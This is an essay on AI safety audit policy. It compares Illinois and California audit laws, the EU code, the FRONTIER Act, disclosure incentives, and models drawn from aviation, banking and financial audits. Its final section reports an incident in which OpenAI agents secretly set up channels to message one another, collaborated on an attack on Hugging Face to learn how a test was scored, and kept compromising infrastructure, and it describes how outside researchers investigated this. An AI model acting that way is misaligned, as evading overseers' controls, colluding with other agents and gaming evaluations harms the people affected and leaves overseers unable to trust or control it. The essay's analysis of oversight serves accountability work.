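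Reviews also carry risks for the developer. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also withhold information, partly because a record that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. The possibility of legal consequences, which is supposed to be a strength of compliance checks, therefore gives staff a reason to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which should ease fear of managers more than fear of lawsuits.

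### Report contents under Illinois and California law

Illinois turned this voluntary check into a legal duty when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the annual audit a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

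California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, regulates the auditors instead. Anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must join a public registry by 2029. The law also specifies what the auditor's report must include. The table compares those requirements, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), with those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

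| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Whether the developer has substantially complied | The results, with the documents needed to show their basis, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards |
| Faults | Any material deviation, with an explanation and the rationale | Each deficiency |
| Recommendations | Any changes that would improve compliance | Measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate |
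| Internal controls | A detailed assessment, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules | The subject of the audit, with no separate item |
| Method | The methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | The scope and objectives |
| Limits | No separate item | Anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in evidence or access |
| Auditors | Names of the personnel, their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them | No separate item |
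| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results | The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law |
| Reader | The public and two state offices, which receive a redacted copy | The audited company |

An Illinois developer has 30 days after it receives the report to publish a redacted copy with a high-level summary. It must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It also has to describe and justify its redactions, as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

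The requirement to explain deviations is one of the best parts of the Illinois law. A developer that skipped a promised test may have been in a hurry, or its staff may have replaced the test with a better one. An explanation in the report gives readers some chance of telling which. The assessment of senior staff is also useful, because a safety officer who can't stop a release may have little effect on whether the company follows its rules.

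The Illinois law, however, doesn't define "substantially complied" or set a level of assurance, though auditors must follow generally accepted standards and best practices. Two firms could therefore do very different amounts of work and publish the same conclusion. California's list would help, since an auditor who lacked access to some models would have to disclose that. But the California auditor only has to give the report to the company, so the public may never read the disclosure.

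Most of the rules an Illinois auditor checks are about conduct. The developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, follow it, and issue a transparency report with each new model. But the same section of the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. To check that rule, an auditor would have to consider whether the developer's claims about danger fit the evidence, which would make the work more like METR's reviews of risk reports.

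A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. An adverse published report is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

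Developers may have trouble finding suitable auditors. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that financial auditors may lack the required expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. It advises its clients to start looking now.

The companion law in California, SB 813, covers verifiers that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. Officials have until January 2028 to write the criteria. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire a verifier. Verifiers must report annually to the state on their own methods, governance and funding. Legislators could use these reports to judge the verifiers, but they wouldn't learn how any developer had performed.

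SB 813 also makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final wording is better suited to a compliance check because a jury can give a developer credit for following its procedures and still consider whether those procedures were good enough.

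### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code's safety chapter asks signatories to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. Signatories can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already on the market, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. They send the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office where confidentiality permits, or explain why they used no evaluators.

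Under the European code, outside evaluators test models but don't check whether the company followed its framework. The developer assesses that itself at least once a year, with the AI Office supervising. Homewood and colleagues had noted a similar self-assessment in the code's third draft. Illinois requires an outsider to examine compliance, but the company only has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess its models. A regulator that wanted to know both whether a company followed the rules and whether its model was dangerous would need to combine the two approaches.

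### Experience with platforms and hiring software

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent compliance audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects any, it must justify that decision and describe what it will do instead.

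The first reports came out in late November 2024, and several of the largest platforms received negative overall opinions. Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, a negative finding on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one minor failure can receive the same grade as one that neglected most of its duties. Readers have to check the findings on each obligation to see how well a platform complied.

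The quality of those findings depends on the rule. An auditor can easily establish whether a platform has published a contact point for its users, but it is harder to establish whether the platform has properly assessed the risks its algorithms create for society, given the shortage of criteria that Brown describes. Enforcement hasn't depended on the audits. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened before any of the audits were due.

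Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a much narrower law. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer posts a summary of the results and notifies candidates that it uses the tool.

The calculation is precisely defined, but very few reports appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or just under 5%, and transparency notices from 13.

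These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs qualify. An employer without a report might have no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

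Illinois should mostly avoid this problem. Its law applies to developers above fixed amounts of revenue and computing power, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Outsiders can still only estimate a developer's computing power, but few people would doubt that OpenAI or Google qualified.

The New York law also sets no pass mark, and this gap matters more for frontier AI. An employer can post results that show a large disparity between groups and keep using the tool while complying fully with the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

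### One finding in three reports

The same evidence can lead to very different reports depending on the examiner's task. Suppose a developer with about 600 researchers claims in its risk report that its new model is very unlikely to automate AI research. Its main evidence is a survey of nine researchers, all of whom agreed.

Nine researchers are too few to support the claim. Even if the company had chosen the nine at random, the survey would still come out unanimous about one time in 20 if 28% of its researchers disagreed (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The researchers could also all be wrong, which a bigger survey wouldn't fix. In its framework, the company says only that it will consult technical staff about research automation before each release and record their answers.

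A public audit conclusion might read:

> The risk report meets the published criteria in all material respects, except for the claim that the model is very unlikely to automate AI research. The developer based that claim mainly on a survey of nine of its 600 researchers, and we could not obtain enough other evidence to support it. We have not concluded that the model can automate this work.

An assessor who was trying to help the company would write something more like this:

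The developer should ask at least 60 randomly chosen researchers who have used the model for at least two weeks, and let them answer with a percentage. If all 60 agree, it is unlikely that more than 5% of the developer's researchers disagree. The developer should also give the model several complete research tasks, because its staff may misjudge what the model can do.

And a compliance finding could be very short:

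> Clause 4.2 of the framework requires the developer to consult technical staff before each release and record their answers. The developer consulted nine researchers 11 days before release and kept a record, so it complied with the clause.

| | Public audit conclusion | Private recommendation | Compliance finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A published standard for the evidence behind safety claims | Whatever would make the evidence more informative | Clause 4.2 of the framework |
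| Evidence | The survey and anything else that bears on the claim | The survey's design, the raw answers and talks with the staff who ran it | A dated record of the consultation |
| Conclusion | The claim lacks support | The company should improve the survey and add tests | The developer complied |
| Reader | Customers, insurers, regulators and the public | The team responsible for the survey | The regulator or the board |
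| Consequence | Readers discount the claim, and the company has a reason to find better evidence | Better evidence, if the team acts on the advice | None |

All three reports are accurate, but someone who read only the compliance finding would be reassured for no good reason. An Illinois auditor might still catch the problem under the rule on misleading statements. If the developer had announced that its research staff agreed with the claim, without mentioning that it had asked only nine of them, the auditor could reasonably call that misleading. A violation would be much harder to establish if the developer had disclosed the number.

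If clause 4.2 instead required the developer to survey at least 50 randomly chosen researchers, the compliance finding would become the most forceful of the three. The auditor wouldn't need an opinion about sampling, the company couldn't argue that nine was enough, and a regulator could seek a penalty. The audit conclusion would be about the same under either version of the clause, because its criteria don't come from the company.

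### Weak frameworks and broken promises

A developer can comply with every rule and still be dangerous. Suppose its framework calls for extra safeguards only when a model can design and produce a biological weapon with no human help. Its new model can guide a novice through most of the steps, which is below that threshold. If the developer runs the promised tests, records the scores, gets the required signatures and releases the model without the extra safeguards, an auditor would correctly report full compliance.

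Suppose a more cautious developer has promised 30 days of outside biology testing before every release. The testers stop after 24 days because the model keeps failing even the easy tasks, and the company releases it with strong safeguards anyway. The company has broken its framework and could face a penalty in Illinois, even though its model is much safer than the careless developer's. An auditor might decide that the company had substantially complied, but the report would still have to explain any material deviation. The careless developer would therefore have the cleaner record.

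Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, companies have a reason to promise less. A company's lawyer will be tempted to replace "30 days" with "an appropriate period". Illinois requires the framework to describe the company's approach to each of the ten subjects, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for most of them. A company can also amend an inconvenient rule, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

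Publication limits this to some extent. Critics can compare frameworks and point out which developer has the vaguest one, and a compliance finding helps them by showing that the company's practice is no better than the document. But they would still be relying on embarrassment. To rule out weak frameworks, a government has to set a minimum standard or have someone judge whether each framework is good enough.

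The federal FRONTIER Act would do both. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to two House committees the same day. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

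The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of compliance with its framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its framework and practices were adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says these assessments would happen every six months and the government would receive the results at the same time as the developer.

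King compares the two jobs to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer. The comparison is fair for a rule such as "publish a report with each new model", but it makes other compliance checks sound too easy. To check that nobody used a model internally before the safety team approved it, an auditor would need access logs, interviews and a way to confirm that the logs were complete.

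Judging adequacy would also bring back the disagreements that a compliance check avoids. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. There is no accepted method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The Under Secretary's regulations might reduce the disagreement, but only if they were far more specific than the definition.

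The bill does give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer hadn't made it. This rule would make verifiers less inclined to please their clients, but it would also tempt them to protect themselves by reporting every weakness they could think of. The developer's engineers would then have to work out which of 200 recommendations mattered.

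## Can one report serve both accountability and learning?

Verifiers who fear losing their licences may report too much, but a developer that could lose customers or a lawsuit over its weaknesses has a reason to disclose as few as possible. If an assessor can use anything staff say against the company, staff will volunteer less, and the assessor will miss faults that only staff knew about. Barring the assessor from using any of it would let staff speak freely, but the assessment would not help regulators or customers hold the company accountable.

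Accountability and learning conflict most when the developer knows about a flaw that an outside assessor probably wouldn't find. If the assessor would find the flaw anyway, the developer gains little by hiding it.

### When disclosure pays

In an invented example, a developer knows that its monitoring system misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, and an assessor is about to arrive. If the assessor publishes the flaw, the developer loses L in sales, reputation and legal costs. The assessor's help in fixing it is worth v. If the developer keeps quiet, the assessor still finds the flaw with probability p. The developer then gains v and loses L, and also incurs a penalty c for concealing the flaw.

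Disclosure is worth v − L to the developer. Concealment is worth nothing if the assessor misses the flaw and v − L − c if the assessor finds it, which averages out at p(v − L − c). Disclosure therefore pays when v − L is greater than p(v − L − c), or, rearranged, when

c > (1 − p)(L − v)/p

Suppose the help is worth 10. The table gives the penalty that c must exceed before the developer does better by disclosing.

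| Chance that the assessor finds the flaw unaided (p) | Publication costs 30 (L = 30) | Publication costs 15 (L = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 380 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |

More access greatly reduces the penalty needed to get honest answers. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty needed at L = 30 falls from 80 to 20, because the developer is more likely to be caught and also less likely to avoid the publicity. An assessor with very little access would get honest answers only if the penalties were very large.

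An assessor can use confidentiality to lower L, the developer's loss from disclosing a problem, by leaving out details that would help an attacker or by waiting for a fix before publishing. If L falls below 10, the developer gains from disclosing even if nobody punishes concealment. But some of L comes from the pressure that outsiders want to put on the developer. If L is low because the public never learns anything useful, the report no longer serves accountability.

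A fine for having a flaw is part of L and makes concealment more attractive, while a fine for hiding one is part of c and makes concealment less attractive. The Illinois penalty for breaking one's own framework is mostly a fine for having the flaw, since a developer that confesses to a breach can face it too. A regulator that wanted candour would fine a company much less for a fault it reported promptly than for one it hid. It would also have to prove that the company knew about the hidden fault. If it could prove this only half the time, the penalty for hiding would have to double, to 160 at p = 0.2 and L = 30.

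The example's biggest omission is the case where the developer doesn't already know about the flaw. A company that faces a heavy penalty for hiding known faults may decide not to look for them. Compliance rules can help, because a regulator can require the company to run certain tests whether or not it wants the results.

The example also treats the company as one person. An engineer may badly want a fault fixed and be little harmed by publicity, so an assessor can learn things in a private interview that an official questionnaire would not reveal. The developer and assessor also usually expect to deal with each other again, so a developer caught hiding something can expect harsher scrutiny next time, which raises c without any law. But the assessor may want another invitation, so it could be reluctant to apply that scrutiny. Finally, v includes only what the help is worth to the developer.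 People outside the company could suffer far more from an unfixed flaw than the developer would.

### The dispute over accountability and learning

Researchers who study foreign aid and nonprofits have argued for decades about whether one report can serve both accountability and learning, because funders expect evaluations of aid projects to do both. *Accountability myopia* (Ebrahim, 2005) challenged the assumption that more accountability is always better. It objected to treating accountability as short-term rule-following and argued for a broader kind that included learning.

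*Confronting the Contradiction* (Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill, 2017), a study of aid evaluation, puts the conflict bluntly: "Learning is crowded out by accountability." It draws on interviews with senior evaluation managers in Sweden and Norway and an analysis of 20 evaluation reports from a 40-year period. The reports established what had happened and allocated praise or blame, but their recommendations were often only loosely connected to the analysis. Outside consultants wrote most of the reports and learned the most, but were not responsible for applying what they learned. When the consultants acted mainly as critics, staff could become defensive. Few people at the aid agencies had time to read the results.

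Reinertsen and colleagues started from the stronger hypothesis that accountability and learning are incompatible, but they abandoned it. People who took part in an evaluation often learned from it, though the lessons rarely reached headquarters, policymakers or the wider public. In a later article, *Accountability versus learning in aid evaluation*, they again concluded that there are real trade-offs. Their sample was small, and they acknowledge that other cases contradict their conclusion, but World Bank evaluators have described a similar problem. *Learning from Evaluation*, by the bank's Independent Evaluation Group, attributes the bank's failure to learn more from its self-evaluations partly to the process of assigning and validating ratings, which distracts people from the lessons.

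By contrast, Guijt (2010), in *Accountability and Learning*, rejects the "myth of incompatibility" and considers the tug-of-war between accountability and learning "nonsensical", because understanding whether a programme works requires both. Kubera (2019), in *Learning and Accountability*, argues that whether the two are compatible depends on whom an organisation answers to. Funders tend to ask whether it followed the plan and the budget, so it learns to carry out the same plan better. The people a programme affects are more likely to ask whether it solved their problem, which can lead the organisation to change the plan.

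The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Independent Evaluation and the Tension Between Accountability and Learning* also favours combining the two, by holding organisations to account for what they learn and how they act on it. But it quotes the evaluation scholar Robert Picciotto's warning that "name and shame" methods cut evaluators off from decision-makers and from unwritten knowledge.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Both could accept a form of accountability in which an organisation answers for how it handles its faults, and neither defends one that consists of punishing missed targets. Outsiders would then judge an AI developer partly by whether it disclosed a flaw and how quickly it fixed it. This works well for flaws that the developer can still repair, but less well for a dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

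Evidence on individuals is mixed too. Pilots who have to answer to superiors seem to draw fewer lessons from a near accident, because they are less willing to imagine how they could have acted differently. But *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks*, a case study of Britain's Royal Air Force, found that accountability helped learning in one of the force's systems and harmed it in another. Professional regulators in an experiment described by Accountable Governance, a public administration research group, recalled information more accurately when they expected to account for their decisions. This last finding is relevant to the assessor, because publication might improve the assessor's judgement even while making a developer's staff more guarded. A report's design has to allow for both effects.

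### Do public audits lead to change?

National audit offices publish performance audits, which examine whether government programmes are efficient and effective. Parliament can use them against a minister, and the audited agency is supposed to use them to improve. *Public sector performance audit* (2018) notes that parliament, managers and the public can place conflicting demands on an audit that serves all three, especially when officials prefer to control what the public hears.

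*Supreme Audit Institutions in a High‐impact Context* (Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues, 2019) surveyed civil servants in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden about what these audits had achieved. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.28 for usefulness, 3.22 for changes made, 3.08 for improvement and 2.69 for use in holding ministers to account. So the audits seem to have helped the agencies somewhat, despite being public.

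Pressure on ministers and change within agencies were associated with different factors. Ministers faced more pressure when media attention had consequences, such as attacks from the opposition, but that attention had no clear link with whether the agency changed anything. Agencies reported more change when they thought the audit report was of high quality and, less certainly, when they regarded the audit office as legitimate. They also reported slightly more change after a stressful audit, which doesn't fit the view that staff must feel comfortable before they will learn.

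These are opinions from people whose own work the auditors had examined. Of 1,202 civil servants contacted, 643 replied, but only 167 answered every question used in the analysis. Johnsen and colleagues review earlier research in which media pressure helped explain the impact of audits in Norway and Estonia but not in Canada. Their survey did not compare public audits with private ones, so it can't show whether the agencies would have learned more from private ones.

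The results may also be too optimistic for AI. *Performance audit and the importance of the public debate* found that most Norwegian audits got only moderate attention from the press and parliament, which made direct dialogue with ministries important. A critical audit of a leading AI developer would probably make headlines around the world, so L in the example would be much higher for the developer than for most of these agencies.

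### Air accidents: causes without blame

Aviation separates learning from punishment. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes their probable causes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's accident report as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. Airlines and manufacturers send engineers to help the board investigate, but may not send lawyers or insurers.

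A company can still be punished for deception. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, safety investigators reported on the causes, and American prosecutors separately charged Boeing with misleading the regulator. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. This is close to the approach recommended in the example, which gives a company some protection if it explains a fault and a heavy penalty if it hides one.

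American pilots can confidentially report near misses and minor violations to NASA, which removes identifying details before others read the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

AI developers could adopt the aviation style of report fairly easily. An investigator can explain which training practice led to an incident without deciding whether the company was negligent. The conditions that make aviation reports reliable would be harder to copy. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and investigators have the wreckage, the flight recorders and the legal power to demand documents, so they are likely to find out what happened. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, the developer may be the only one who knows, and in a voluntary audit the assessor sees only what the developer lets it see.

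Anonymity would also protect AI companies much less than airlines. When NASA writes "an airline", it could mean any of hundreds, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the details of an incident would often identify the company. A contract between a developer and an assessor cannot prevent a court from ordering them to hand over a report, so legislators would have to create that protection. They should probably limit it to the investigator's analysis, as American law does for aviation, because a developer could otherwise make damaging facts unusable in court by telling them to an assessor first.

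### Banks: private findings and public orders

Anthropic compared METR's embedded staff to bank examiners, who keep most of their findings confidential. US examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, management and other matters, and the bank may not publish the ratings. If a serious problem persists, the regulator can issue a formal order, which it normally has to make public. A bank can therefore admit a weakness in private, knowing that failure to fix it could lead to a public order.

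Confidential findings can also go unheeded. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had the information and the power to act on it, but they moved too slowly. Depositors couldn't see the findings, so they couldn't add pressure.

Banking has a special reason for secrecy, since news of a weakness can start a run that destroys an otherwise sound bank. The nearest equivalent in AI is a description of an unpatched security hole, which an attacker could use at once. The same reasoning doesn't justify withholding a finding that a developer's safety case rests on poor evidence, because publishing it would embarrass the developer without making its models more dangerous.

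The banking arrangement also depends on a regulator that can inspect whatever it likes and order repairs, and a private assessor can do neither. Computer security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and assessors could make a similar agreement with developers. A developer that repaired a fault in time would then get a mild report instead of a damaging one. The deadline would need some flexibility, because retraining a model can take longer than patching software, and publishing an attack that still works could hurt people who had no part in the delay.

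### The audit opinion and the management letter

Financial auditors use a separate document for each purpose. They give the public an opinion on the accounts and give managers a private letter that describes weaknesses in the company's controls and recommends improvements. International standards require auditors to report significant weaknesses in writing to the people who oversee the company, typically the board or its audit committee. At most large listed companies in the United States, the auditor must also publish an adverse opinion on the controls if there is a material weakness, meaning one that could reasonably let a material error into the accounts.

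The seriousness of a fault therefore determines who hears about it. AVERI's plan for full, redacted and public versions of an audit report similarly gives different readers different amounts of detail. METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI produced a detailed private report and a short public one, but no audit opinion.

Of the three models, this one carries over best to a small number of AI developers. It needs no new government agency and doesn't rely on anonymity, and an assessor could use it with a single company. It is again difficult to decide what counts as material. A developer and its assessor could argue for weeks over whether a gap in monitoring is serious enough to publish, and readers would see only the result. Published counts of findings and repairs, like those METR gave for gpt-oss, would help outsiders notice if a company kept getting serious findings downgraded or left them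 unrepaired.

### Would a longer public report help?

A private letter leaves the public with only a short opinion. One remedy is to make the public document longer. Britain tried this in 2013, when it began requiring auditors of large listed companies to describe the risks of material misstatement that had most affected their work.

*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that switched to the new format with others that kept the old one, over the four years around the change. It found no evidence that the switch significantly affected investors' reactions to the reports' release or auditors' fees. Later research suggests that investors already knew about the risks, often from the companies' earnings announcements and earlier annual reports. That research could have detected a share price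 movement of about 0.2% for each extra risk disclosed, so it is unlikely to have missed a meaningful reaction.

Longer reports can also become repetitive. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (2022) cites a study of more than 3,000 Australian audit reports in which 70% of the companies had the same "key audit matters", the Australian name for the risks an auditor highlights.

Detail could still be useful in AI audits despite these results. Analysts and journalists follow large listed companies closely, and the accounts are public. Outsiders know much less about a developer's internal models, so an auditor can tell them more that is new. For example, METR corrected the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey, an error that nobody outside the company could have discovered. But a general explanation of why cyberattacks and loss of control are serious risks would tell readers nothing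 new, however long it was. Share prices are also a narrow test of usefulness, because a hospital choosing an AI model or a regulator deciding where to inspect might use information that investors ignore.

### A comparison that could settle the question

None of these studies tested whether staff tell an assessor less when its findings will be published than when they will stay private. AI developers and assessors could test this by randomly choosing between two designs before each assessment. Under one, the assessor would publish its findings after 90 days, leaving out only instructions for attacks. Under the other, it would publish a conclusion and put the rest in a private letter. Staff would learn which design had been chosen before their interviews. Each developer would go through both designs several times, so that differences in candor between companies didn't distort the comparison.

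A second team would later examine the company's internal records to find which flaws staff had known about at the time, and count how many of those staff had disclosed to the first team. It would also retest the repairs. To measure accountability, the researchers could give the public reports to regulators and customers and ask them to predict the second team's findings, such as which safeguards still failed. If a report helps outsiders hold a developer accountable, its readers should predict these findings more accurately than people who saw only the company's own announcements.

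If staff were just as candid under full publication, the only remaining reason for private letters would be to protect dangerous details. If staff disclosed far less and the readers' predictions barely improved, full publication would be hard to defend. If the result fell in between, people would have to decide how much learning to give up for better public information, a choice that can't be settled by experiment.

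This would be slow because there are few developers. Suppose staff disclose 70% of known flaws under the private design and 50% under full publication. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 93 independent flaws under each design. Flaws at one company tend to resemble each other, so they would need more than that, and collecting them could take several years. Staff might also stop writing flaws down once they knew a second team would read the records, so that team would need to interview people as well.

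As a much easier first step, assessors could record in every engagement which faults staff volunteered and which the assessors had to find, and publish the totals. If they started soon, they would have a baseline before Illinois begins requiring developers to publish redacted audit reports in 2028. A later fall in the share of volunteered faults would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because much else about the companies will have changed too, but it would be the first direct evidence on candour at AI developers.

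## Who decides what is published?

Assessors of unreleased models generally sign an agreement with the developer before they see anything confidential. The agreement gives the developer several ways to shape the report, and readers can detect only some of them. For example, an assessor can publish how many faults the developer's staff volunteered only if the agreement allows it.

### The developer's levers

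The bluntest control a developer can have over a report is the right to approve it, because it can then keep the whole report from the public. There are decent reasons to want this power. An assessor who is new to a company may not know that readers could use a harmless-looking number to work out how much computing power went into a model, or that a detail would help someone get round a safeguard. But a developer could also use the power to suppress a damaging conclusion or bargain for a milder one.

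A narrower kind of approval covers only the non-public facts in a report, not the whole text. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR prepared a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, including the conclusions.

Redaction suits information that would help attackers or competitors, but the most commercially sensitive facts are often also the best evidence. For example, how a developer trained a model is a trade secret, and it is one of the first things an investigator needs to know to explain why the model misbehaves. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Redactions may leave the reader with a conclusion and very little of the evidence for it.

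Delaying publication gives a developer time to fix a security hole before anyone reads about it. It can also hold a finding back until the model has been on sale for months and few people care. The public summary of METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI took ten weeks to appear, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time was needed for repairs. OpenAI can also request publication delays under its newer agreements, according to its November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

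Developers also limit which employees an assessor may talk to. This keeps staff from accidentally revealing secrets and keeps one person's offhand remark from being published as the company's position. It can also hide disagreement. An engineer who thinks a safeguard doesn't work is less likely to say so with a minder in the room, and may never be allowed to meet the assessor.

Finally, a developer can withdraw access or decline to renew it. It needs some power of this kind in case an assessor leaks information or gets hacked. Hacking is a realistic risk, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. But an assessor that wants to return may soften a report without being asked, and this form of influence is the hardest to detect because it leaves no redactions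 or missing chapters. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the firm Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### How the Hugging Face report was made

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to message one another during a hacking test in which the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

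OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a draft-by-draft account of how they produced their report, a rare record of a developer's influence on an outside investigation.

That influence began with the scope. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The researchers would not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

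OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. Setting the scope arguably gives a developer more control over what is published than redaction does, because the developer doesn't need to remove findings that nobody was allowed to look for.

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI added about 200 more, then supplied the full contents of the main message board late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from this material. They asked for more but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps clearly, and OpenAI chose to have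 them go ahead.

On the second visit, the researchers measured how much their transcripts were missing. They took a random sample of messages, found 15 related to the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three were in their transcripts, though a more detailed search by OpenAI later raised that to six. OpenAI then repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the researchers' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited them back a third time and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search. The final set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

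METR doesn't say why OpenAI went further than it had first agreed to. The company may have just needed time to assemble the data. But otherwise it would have faced an embarrassing public report whose authors said they had seen less than a third of the activity. If this influenced OpenAI, the right to publish limitations helped the investigation more than any formal right of access did.

### What OpenAI changed in the text

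OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It commented on four drafts. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. They left one out because they weren't sure they had understood it, and a paraphrase would have made it look clearer than it was.

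OpenAI also removed some numbers, some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved, and part of a method for estimating how much of the record was missing. The report marks these gaps. According to a statement on its first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text notes.

The researchers also accepted feedback on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

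The disclosure in the footnote is admirable, and it confirms what critics of voluntary access suspect. There is no reason to think the researchers stated anything they didn't believe. But emphasis and tone affect what a busy reader takes away, and outsiders can't compare the drafts to see how much these changed.

OpenAI didn't pay METR for the investigation, but it gave the researchers free credits to use its models, worth about $400,000 at the prices it charges customers. The researchers used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, because most were extremely long and three people could not have read them all. The work depended on these credits, and on OpenAI letting the researchers process text ten times as fast by the third visit as on the first.

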